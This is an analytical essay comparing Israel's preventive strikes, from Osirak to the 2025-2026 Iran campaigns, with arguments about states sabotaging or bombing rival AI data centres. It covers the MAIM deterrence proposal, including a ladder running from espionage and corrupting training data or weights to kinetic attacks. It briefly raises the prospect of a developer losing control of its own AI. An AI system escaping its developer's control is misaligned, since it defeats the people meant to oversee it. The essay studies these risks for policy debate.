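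The danger was four years away, but the reactor's fuel made the decision urgent. Israeli leaders expected the reactor to be running by July 1981, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Iraqi civilians. Begin also expected to lose an election that summer, and he doubted that a Labour government would carry out the raid.

Israel's cabinet approved the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor by ten votes to six in October 1980. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s flew low across Jordan and Saudi Arabia, destroyed the reactor and returned without loss. The United States condemned the raid and briefly suspended deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. In a statement that December, Begin called the raid "national self-defense" (JTA, *Text of Begin's Statement*, 1981).

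Begin thought the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by five years. RAND doubts that it caused any delay overall. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but Saddam Hussein put far more money into a secret programme that pursued several routes to bomb material at once, in concealed buildings. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, its planners knew about only a few of these sites. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records and interviewed Iraqi scientists for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without a firm plan to do so, and that the raid gave Saddam a reason to commit himself.

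Defenders of the raid reply that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. That is possible, but the raid led Iraq to replace a reactor that Israel could watch with a secret programme. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped that programme.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar, nearly 500 kilometres from the Golan. This time Israel had months of warning, because its intelligence services had obtained photographs of the inside of the building that spring. American officials later said the reactor had been close to operating. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it himself but did not try to stop Israel. The raid destroyed the building, and Israel said nothing about it for more than ten years. Its silence allowed President Bashar al-Assad to deny that the reactor had existed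 and gave him less reason to retaliate.

Syria cleared the site and, as far as anybody knows, never tried again. It was poorer than Iraq and relied on North Korean help, and a civil war began there in 2011. So whether a bombed programme comes back larger depends on whether the state still has the money, scientists and determination.

The raids on Iraq and Syria were both preventive, and narrow borders explain neither. By 1981 Israel had a peace treaty with Egypt that kept large Egyptian forces out of most of Sinai, and it still held the Golan and the West Bank. Neither Iraq nor Syria was about to invade. Israel's small size did matter because, as RAND notes, a few nuclear bombs on its main cities would in effect have destroyed the country, but a wider buffer zone would not have helped against that. Israeli leaders feared what their enemy would be able to do later, and no Iraqi promise could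 have reassured them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

### After October 2023

On 7 October 2023 fighters from Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Israel was far stronger than Hamas, which had no air force or tanks. Many Israelis concluded that their government had relied too much on deterrence and early warning. They wanted to keep enemies further from the border and attack them before they grew strong.

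Within days of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, urged a pre-emptive attack on Hezbollah, the Lebanese group allied with Iran. President Joe Biden pressed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu against it, and Israel held back. In August 2024 about 100 Israeli aircraft hit Hezbollah rocket launchers shortly before a barrage the group had planned. RAND would class that strike as "operational preemption", because the two sides were already fighting.

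Israel also took more land. It cleared a strip inside Gaza, kept positions in southern Lebanon after a ceasefire, and moved into Syrian territory beyond the Golan when Assad fell in December 2024. The defence minister, Israel Katz, said in April 2025 that troops would stay in these zones under any temporary or permanent arrangement.

On 13 June 2025, after its buffers had grown, Israel began its largest preventive campaign up to that point, which suggests that land is not a substitute for striking first. About 200 aircraft attacked Iranian commanders, scientists, air defences and nuclear sites, including the main enrichment plant at Natanz, some 1,600 kilometres from Israel. Defence Minister Israel Katz called the attack pre-emptive. But the US director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and American and Iranian officials were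 due to meet for talks two days after the attack began.

Israel had rarely been safer from a conventional attack. It had badly weakened Hezbollah, Assad was gone, and Israeli raids in 2024 had damaged Iran's air defences. This gave Israel an opportunity that might not last. The Israeli government also said that Iran was getting close to a bomb, so Israel had reason to act soon out of fear as well as opportunity.

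The United States joined Israel's strikes on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites, including the Fordow plant inside a mountain. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, before a ceasefire on 24 June. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months, in an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, to about two years, in a later Pentagon statement. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

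Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again, this time with wider aims. Strikes on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states, where its targets included data centres. It is too early to say how far the second campaign will set back an Iranian bomb, but both governments had soon decided that the first had not achieved enough.

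### Depth or American consent

Comparing Israel's main decisions helps separate the effect of depth from that of outside pressure. The table leaves out the limited strike of August 2024 and starts with 1956, when Israel attacked Egypt alongside Britain and France. RAND classes that attack as preventive as well, so even in the years of narrow borders, one of Israel's two big first strikes was not pre-emptive.

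| Decision | Depth on land | Great-power support | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt, October 1956 | Little | Britain and France took part | Attacked |
| Egypt, late May 1967 | Little | The United States objected | Waited |
| Egypt, June 1967 | Little | The United States no longer objected firmly | Attacked |
| Egypt and Syria, October 1973 | More | Israel expected the United States to object | Waited |
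| Osirak, June 1981 | More | Begin expected a tolerable reaction | Attacked |
| Al-Kibar, September 2007 | More | The United States knew and did not object | Attacked |
| Hezbollah, October 2023 | More | The United States objected | Waited |
| Iran, June 2025 | More | The United States acquiesced, then joined | Attacked |
| Iran, February 2026 | More | The United States took part | Attacked |

Depth on land predicts these decisions poorly. Israel attacked in two of the three cases where it had little depth and in four of the six where it had more, which is the same rate. The attitude of outside powers fits all nine decisions in the table. Nine decisions are too few to establish a rule, and politicians may prefer to blame American pressure rather than admit their own doubts. But the two decisions in 1967 are hard to explain any other way, because the American attitude differed between them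 while Israel's borders were the same.

The Israeli cabinet was split over the Osirak raid. According to RAND, ministers disagreed mainly about how badly other countries would react. Dayan, by then foreign minister, opposed the raid. Ariel Sharon, who supported it, pointed out that Iran's failed air attack on the reactor in September 1980 had drawn little protest.

Depth probably still matters, but mostly by changing how much a state loses by waiting. In 1973 Israel could hold off, as the Americans wished, and survive a bad first week. In 1967 each day of waiting hurt Israel, yet it still held off for about two weeks. A state with little depth will press harder for permission to strike and be quicker to strike without it.

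### The wider record

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter found three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War. Accepting Kurtulus's objection would leave two. China had more land and people to fall back on than almost any other country, so in one of the three cases the state that struck first did not lack strategic depth.

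Reiter's count does not settle the matter, because it shows what share of wars were pre-emptive. Premise 1 is about how often exposed states strike first when they fear an attack, and measuring that would require a complete list of the occasions when they did not, which nobody has. Still, some exposed states have gone a long time without striking first. The centre of Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from North Korea, and South Korea's armed forces have a published plan for destroying northern missiles before launch, but they have never used it.

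South Korea's exposure even gave it a reason to oppose a strike. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. By his own account, South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, argued strongly against it, because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in response. Exposure makes it dangerous to start a war as well as to wait for one, so in Fearon's model it can increase both the first-strike advantage and the combined costs of war. Alliances also make waiting safer. South Korea and West Germany could wait partly because American troops were stationed on their territory.

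Some states with enormous strategic depth have also attacked first. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, in what RAND calls a classic preventive attack. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and President Vladimir Putin later called the invasion a pre-emptive response to Western aggression.

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China tested its first bomb in October 1964. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would become America's main enemy, and some Pentagon officials wanted to bomb the production sites. RAND gives several reasons why neither he nor Lyndon Johnson did so. A strike would have had serious political consequences, and planners could not be sure they had found every site. Even a successful attack would only have delayed the programme. The Soviet Union, whose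 cooperation might have made a strike acceptable, was not interested. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought conventional bombing feasible but suggested considering nuclear weapons, which nobody else was willing to do.

China did get the bomb, and RAND finds that the worst American fears did not come true, though this does not prove that such fears are always exaggerated. The United States had seriously considered using force to stop another great power from getting a weapon it dreaded, and decided against it.

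### The closest precedent for a strike on compute

Israel's record supports only a narrower version of premise 1, that a lack of depth pushes a state towards striking first when it expects an attack soon, has a very effective first strike available, and cannot wait without serious harm. Israel in June 1967 met the last two conditions and at least partly met the first. Few other states have been in that position, and Israel held back while its main supporter objected.

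Osirak is a much closer precedent for an attack on an AI training facility, since Israel feared what a large, fixed site would produce and thought it would soon lose the chance to destroy it. A government that feared a rival's training run could reason in almost the same way, and the width of its own territory would hardly matter. The campaigns against Iran are closer than Osirak in one respect, since Iran already had enriched uranium that it could move and hide, much as a developer can copy model weights to another site.

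On this reading, the risk of strikes on AI facilities depends on how much a state fears its rival's future power, whether it thinks time is running out, and what it expects to happen after a strike. All of Israel's preventive strikes were against enemies without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China would each be attacking a nuclear power. But Israel also had to worry each time about how Washington would react, and neither the United States nor China depends on a protector in that way.

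## The case for applying the same logic to AI

Premise 2, in its strongest form, is that a state lacks depth against a rival's AI if it could not recover once that AI gave the rival a decisive lead. The premise cannot be about territory, because the United States and China can each lose a lot of ground and still fight on. Israeli planners had a similar fear, that their country could not recover from losing a single war. A government that expects no chance to recover has a reason to act early, however large its country is.

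### Depth against a rival's success

Land gives no protection against a cyberweapon, but time and reserves, the other two parts of strategic depth, apply to AI fairly well. Time is the period in which a state that has fallen behind can still catch up, and reserves are the chips, engineers and weapons it would still have after its rival's breakthrough. The state that is behind has plenty of depth if leads in AI tend to last a year and then shrink, but very little if they grow by themselves.

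A lead in AI could grow by itself if AI systems took over AI research, and the leader's government could then turn the advantage into weapons. The worst case for the other side is an attack on its nuclear forces. FAI's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) explains that nuclear deterrence depends on each side's weapons surviving the other's first strike. Planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple the enemy's arsenal before it can be used, which could start and finish a war in hours. If a large enough lead in AI made such an attack possible, it could cripple the victim's nuclear forces as Israel crippled the Egyptian air force on the morning of 5 June 1967.

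The size of the lead matters more than who reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that ASI has no sharp threshold, so reaching it a week before a rival would not make a country supreme. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably keep its power.

The main parts of the Israeli case all have counterparts in AI, though some match better than others.

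| Israel in 1967 | Counterpart in AI | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow waist: one armoured thrust could cut the country in two | A small gap in capability that automated research could turn into an unbeatable lead | Well, if leads really grow that way |
| Enemy air force: Egyptian warplanes standing in the open | The rival's data centres, with power and cooling equipment outdoors | Partly, since the planes could have bombed Israel that day and a data centre cannot bomb anyone |
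| Mobilisation: Egyptian divisions crossed Sinai while Israel's own call-up drained its economy | The rival moves its chips to automated AI research, and its lead grows each month | Partly, since waiting costs the state that is behind its relative position but does not paralyse its economy |
| Trigger: Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran | The rival starts fully automated AI research | Poorly, since Nasser announced the closure and a developer could keep quiet |

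The analogy also merges two weaknesses that belong to different states. An attacker that could not absorb its rival's success (it lacks "attacker's depth") has a motive to strike. If the target's facilities are exposed (it lacks "target's depth"), the attacker also has an opportunity. A government that could absorb its rival's success has little reason to bomb even an exposed data centre, and a government that could not may still leave a well-protected one alone because the attack would fail.

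In June 1967 Israel lacked attacker's depth because its territory was narrow, and Egypt lacked target's depth because its aircraft were parked in the open. These weaknesses need different remedies. Burying data centres gives the leading state more target's depth, but starting to do so can backfire, because its rival sees the chance to strike disappearing. Begin faced a similar deadline at Osirak, where he wanted to bomb the reactor before it was running. Giving the lagging state more attacker's depth, for example through nuclear forces that no AI could find, reduces its motive to strike without setting a deadline.

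Israel's air strike destroyed much of Egypt's ability to hit back, whereas a strike on data centres would leave the rival's missiles and submarines untouched.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.

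*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the speed of automated research. Suppose a developer had an AI that did world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and ran 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall research sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. The paper calls this an "intelligence recursion" and argues that it could turn a modest lead into superintelligence.

A state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons that nobody else had. Some would let it dominate its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. Others would undermine deterrence itself, by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down incoming missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result a "strategic monopoly", meaning that the rivals would survive only if the leader let them.

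The rival has reason to worry even if it trusts the leader's promises of good behaviour, because the leader might lose control of its own system. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default outcome if a recursion runs at full speed with existing safeguards. The rival's survival is therefore at risk whether the leader succeeds or fails. This part of the AI case is arguably stronger than anything in Israel's, since Israel never had to fear that the Egyptian army would attack against Nasser's orders.

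A government that accepts all this will try to disable the project. The paper arranges its options in a ladder:

1. Espionage: spies and hackers find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers corrupt the training data or the weights, or make chips fail more often, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Overt cyberattacks: hackers shut down the cooling or the power supply.
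4. Kinetic attacks: missiles, bombs or other physical weapons hit the data centres or their power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: the attacker hits many data centres, or threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. Their argument is therefore a much more direct reason to expect sabotage than bombing, which becomes likely only if less escalatory measures fail. Delaney draws the awkward conclusion that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because a rival that cannot monitor or hack a project may bomb it instead.

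On this account, the leader can do little to protect itself. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building underground would take three to five times as long, could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would make the site hard to cool or expand. The site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a government considering a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to cripple the project, and so should not try.

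So MAIM predicts both attacks and restraint. If deterrence works, nobody bombs a data centre, and the threat raises the risk of a strike only when one side doubts it or decides to gamble.

The paper's main proposal for keeping the standoff stable is to leave the facilities vulnerable. It follows the precedent of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. By the same reasoning, states should agree not to fortify their data centres, because even a rumour of fortification could start a panic. They should also build them far from cities, as they once did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people, though this would also make an attack easier to order. Inspections would help a rival distinguish a site that is building a dangerous model from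 one that only serves customers.

Some game theory supports the idea that sabotage is the default. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the US-China race as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Both sides would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This result follows almost directly from the choice of game. States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, and the paper's later models allow for repeated play, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes.

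### Answers to the critics

Several researchers, including some at RAND, criticized the proposal in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state bidding for total dominance is the one being coercive, that its rivals can treat the bid as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to shift as governments grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Current law does not support them, and their reply assumes that a rival can recognise such a bid. That could be hard, because a company may train a very powerful model to sell to customers in the same building and on the same chips that a government would use to seek dominance.

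Critics also objected that MAIM invites attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. They have a point, since Israeli leaders feared Osirak without any published theory. But a government that has rehearsed a series of escalating attacks has them ready to use, which could make war harder to avoid, as Israel's announced triggers could.

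Rehman's group also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival has to spend money on protection, which slows it down, and if it continues despite repeated warnings, it reveals its intentions.

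This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but it makes MAIM less like deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM does not rest on retaliation, because rivals would disrupt a project as soon as it looked like an imminent threat. They compare it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States had bombed Iran once when they wrote and did so again five months later, so a government that chose this policy might have to repeat its attacks.

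In their most worrying passage, which is about Russia, they write that a country with a weak AI industry might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is a very clear example of premise 2. China could hope to catch up, whereas Russia would have hardly any attacker's depth in AI and would have to rely on its nuclear weapons. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects.

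### How likely each step is

Delaney breaks MAIM into three claims and gives each a rough probability, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China does the attacking:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
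3. If China does that, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will accurately describe events. Whether that outcome would be good depends, according to Delaney, on how bad a nuclear war would be, how hard it is to make ASI safe, and how one values a future that China shares with the United States compared with one that the United States dominates.

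The first claim is about Chinese beliefs. Chinese intelligence services can probably follow American progress closely, but forecasting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than spying on it. Many influential people in China also seem to doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the danger too late. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese warhead.

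The main reason to expect Chinese action, as the second claim does, is that Beijing would not trust Washington to leave its government alone. Beijing would feel this distrust even though the United States might have a decisive advantage and still decide that a war to overthrow the Chinese government was not worth fighting. But China might hold back because it feared retaliation, or because it expected to copy American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. The United States could also add computing power in small steps, so that no single step seemed to justify a war.

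Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions runs from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high above the United States, and he thinks the more extreme actions are much less likely. So none of his figures is the chance that somebody bombs a data centre. They do imply a 17 percent chance, which he does not state, that China does serious damage to American AI development and the United States refuses to back down. Bombing seems most likely in that case, since less drastic methods would already have failed to stop the programme. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM could predict hostile acts fairly well but stability poorly.

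### The American debate in 2026

Most discussion of MAIM has the United States in front and China attacking. The report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, also deals with the opposite case. Its author, Jacob Stokes, does not predict whether AGI will arrive. He stipulates a world in which it exists or is about to, and examines the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

- both states are pursuing AGI;
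- one state is on the cusp of it;
- one state has it and the other does not;
- both have it.

A preventive strike would make most sense in the second phase, before the system exists. In the third, an attacker could only try to limit its use.

Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, a loss of control, and knock-on effects in politics. He also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. A strike meant to stop AGI might therefore hit a programme that mostly serves other purposes.

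The executive summary recommends a scenario exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI programme, but does not mention bombing. It also advises the government to track the inputs to AGI, prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and open diplomatic channels with China that cover the subject.

The report also says that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", according to Wilkins, who quotes a passage on how a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极* (2026), a Chinese-language news article whose title means "extremely reckless", adds that Stokes's options include preventive strikes before China has AGI. He presents them as options for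 the government to study and does not call for an attack.

At an online event on 3 September, a week after publication, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to how earlier officials learned the science of nuclear weapons and used it to develop policy. Some coverage mixed these remarks with quotations from the report. Wilkins also writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, although Stokes explicitly leaves that open.

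One critic in Washington, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers and called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centres over how China might one day use them. This is the standard objection to preventive war, that the attacker causes a certain harm to avoid a speculative one.

RAND has run exercises on the arrival of AGI, and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that AGI would reward whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A belief in first-mover advantage can therefore make a government hastier as well as more hostile, even if the belief is false.

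### When a shift in power makes war the better choice

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* states how large and how fast a shift in power must be before the declining side does better by fighting immediately. This condition is separate from the one for first-strike advantage, so it can hold even when neither side would gain from surprise.

Suppose A is rising and B is declining, and each year they divide something worth 1. Let δ be how much next year counts compared with this year. The whole stream, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9. The winner of a war keeps the whole stream. Let q1 be A's chance of winning a war this year, q2 its chance next year, and c the damage a war does to B.

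- If B fights now, it can expect (1 − q1)/(1 − δ) − c.
- If B waits, the most A can offer it this year is everything, which is worth 1. Next year A will be stronger, and will leave B only as much as B could get by fighting then. That is (1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c, which B multiplies by δ because it comes a year later.

B does better by fighting now if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

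δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)²

Under this formula, B fights when A is about to grow so strong so quickly that even getting everything this year would not make up for B's later losses. The formula assumes that fighting next year would still be worth something to B. A would like to avoid war by promising B generous treatment later, but B cannot rely on that promise because of the commitment problem.

The example below uses δ = 0.9 and c = 1. A ends up equally strong in both columns, but takes one year to get there in one and ten years in the other.

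| | Fast shift | Slow shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's chance of winning this year (q1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A's chance of winning next year (q2) | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| A's chance of winning after ten years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| What B expects from war now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The most B can get by waiting | 1.9 | 5.14 |
| δq2 − q1, compared with c(1 − δ)² = 0.01 | 0.32, so B fights | −0.004, so B waits |

In the slow case, A can keep the peace each year by offering B a share that B prefers to war, and that share shrinks as B weakens. In the fast case, A cannot offer enough. Superintelligence would therefore be much less likely to cause a war if it changed the balance of power over ten years rather than one, even if the final balance were the same.

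Even in the fast case, B should wait if the damage it would suffer in a war exceeds 5, half the value of everything in dispute, because it would then do better to take this year's offer and lose the rest. Nuclear retaliation could easily do that much damage.

In Fearon's model, the declining state, B, can stop the shift in power only by fighting a war over everything. A strike on data centres is a more limited attempt to hold q2 down. If the rival did not retaliate, a strike would harm B far less than a war would, so B might choose to strike when it would never choose war. If the rival did retaliate, B could end up in the war it had meant to avoid.

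The leader could try to make its promises believable. Delaney suggests that the United States might give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and make the AI block any attempt to create a system without that rule. He suspects Washington would not want to constrain itself that much, and Beijing would also need a way to verify the rule. Hendrycks and Khoja are more pessimistic, and think that American promises would not reassure Russia, for example.

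### Why this is prevention

Advocates of MAIM use both "preventive" and "preemptive". *Superintelligence Strategy* defines MAIM as "preventive sabotage", and another version of its summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a large American project would be vulnerable to "preemptive attack". Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemption" for the sabotage they recommend and reserve "preventive war" for what Russia might do if sabotage failed.

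They can call it pre-emption because they describe a rival's sole possession of ASI as an imminent threat. In their account, the rival is about to become too strong to stop, but it may have no plan to attack anyone, and in many versions it has not finished building the system. Acting at that point is prevention by the definitions that RAND and most political scientists use. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, accordingly analyses AGI using the variables that shape the risk of preventive war.

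If the leader in AI were already preparing to use its system against the other side's nuclear forces, a strike would be pre-emptive. But the data centres might by then be the wrong target, because weapons the AI had helped design could already be deployed.

Israel's decision in 1967 owed a good deal to first-strike advantage, which depends on geography and on how exposed each side's forces are. The AI case depends on the power-shift condition, in which geography matters only if it changes the cost of war or the odds of winning it. A country with an ocean on either side could therefore still meet that condition.

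## The case against: nuclear forces and resilience already give the great powers depth

Premise 2 is that a state which falls behind in AI could not absorb its rival's success. Sceptics accept that AGI could make one country much richer and its armed forces much better, but doubt it would let that country conquer or disarm a nuclear power. If they are right, the United States and China already have the depth that Israel lacked in 1967, because whichever fell behind could still destroy an attacker's cities.

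One of these sceptics is James Fearon, whose 1995 model explains how a sudden shift in power can cause war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AGI would not cause such a shift between nuclear powers. In terms of the 1995 model, the leading country's chance of winning a war would hardly rise, however fast its economy grew.

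### Why the state that comes second could survive

Fearon starts from the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on its armed forces, its economy and its allies. North Korea's population is less than half of South Korea's and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous, even though the United States has thousands more.

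Israel needed land in 1967 because losing the conventional battle could have meant losing the country. A nuclear power that loses a conventional battle can still threaten the winner with nuclear attack. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government normally cares more about its own survival than its enemy does about overthrowing it.

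AGI would undo this only if it let its owner disarm the enemy in a first strike or defend almost perfectly against nuclear attack. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at about the same time. AI might get much better at finding them, but thousands of sensors, missiles and people would still have to work as intended in an operation nobody could rehearse at full scale. Fearon therefore doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also add decoys. Fearon cites the nuclear analyst Edward Geist, who argues that lack of information makes the tracking problem intractable for any computer. If AI did make the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out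 of reach of ships built to hunt them.

Destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike would be much harder than what the Israeli air force did on 5 June 1967. Israel could have survived a few Egyptian bombers getting through, but a government that missed one missile submarine could lose several of its largest cities.

An attacker might instead use a cyberattack to cut the links between a government and its nuclear forces. Fearon thinks the effect would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back. Defenders can disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders in codes that sender and receiver look up in printed random tables.

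Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the objects a defender has to track. Nuclear weapons can also be delivered without missiles. A state that had lost faith in its missiles might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory and hide them there, much as large amounts of drugs already get past governments. Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

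Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear deterrence would then be a minor concern. Short of that, he sees limits that intelligence alone does not remove. No AI could predict which plan of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. A brilliant weapon design also does not change the balance of power until factories have built the weapon and soldiers have learned to use it. That takes thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other, and the rival can respond in the meantime.

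He does expect AGI to be dangerous in other ways. His main worries are terrorists with biological weapons, and propaganda that makes societies harder to govern. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about either, and he thinks the United States and China may have reason to cooperate on bioterrorism.

### Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence anyway?

AI could make nuclear deterrence less reliable without making a disarming strike certain to work. Fearon concedes that AGI might improve the odds that a first strike on today's forces would succeed and reduce the retaliation an attacker should expect. He thinks the threatened state would take countermeasures, which could be costly and dangerous if they led to an arms race or looser control over nuclear weapons. He doubts that better odds would tempt a leader into a planned attack, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears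 the other will strike first, the same problem of first-strike advantage that Egypt and Israel faced in 1967.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have both worked on these questions at the Carnegie Endowment, take a similar view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, they treat second-strike capability as central to deterrence. Rodriguez, the interviewer, summarizes them as saying that AI could plausibly improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures limit how much this helps.

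Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state with sole access to superintelligence could develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else, which is a stronger reply than citing any single wonder weapon. Fearon's countermeasures all take time, and a state might still be moving its submarines when the next threat appeared. The dispute is then about which side can move faster. The defender has an advantage at first, because it needs only a few surviving warheads while the attacker has to eliminate nearly all of them. That advantage would shrink if AI sped up building weapons as much as inventing them, and nobody knows whether AI would do that.

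An article in Lawfare argues that the leader in the AGI race should worry too. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not "rule the world". If AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger, including the winner. There is therefore much less motive to strike training facilities if deterrence is expected to survive than if AGI is expected to undermine it.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, challenges the sceptics on different grounds, suggesting that a government might consider the loss of sovereignty worse than nuclear destruction, in which case the threat of retaliation would no longer restrain it. But Fearon argues that a nuclear power would not have to choose between the two, because it could use its weapons to protect its sovereignty. The Lowy argument works only if AGI lets its owner dominate another country in a way that nuclear threats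 cannot stop, such as by mass manipulation of its politics. Fearon considers that fanciful and expects more division and distrust instead.

On balance, the sceptics have the stronger case about what AGI could do to a well-prepared nuclear power. Their case is less useful for predicting what governments will do, because a government that doesn't believe it may attack anyway.

Karl Mueller, the lead author of RAND's *Striking First*, argues in another chapter of the collection that, for deterrence, the rate of progress towards AGI and the real consequences of reaching it matter less than what leaders believe about them. A disarming strike may be impossible, but a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one could still bomb that rival's data centres. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and another contributor, warns that such a government might feel an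 "imperative to strike first".

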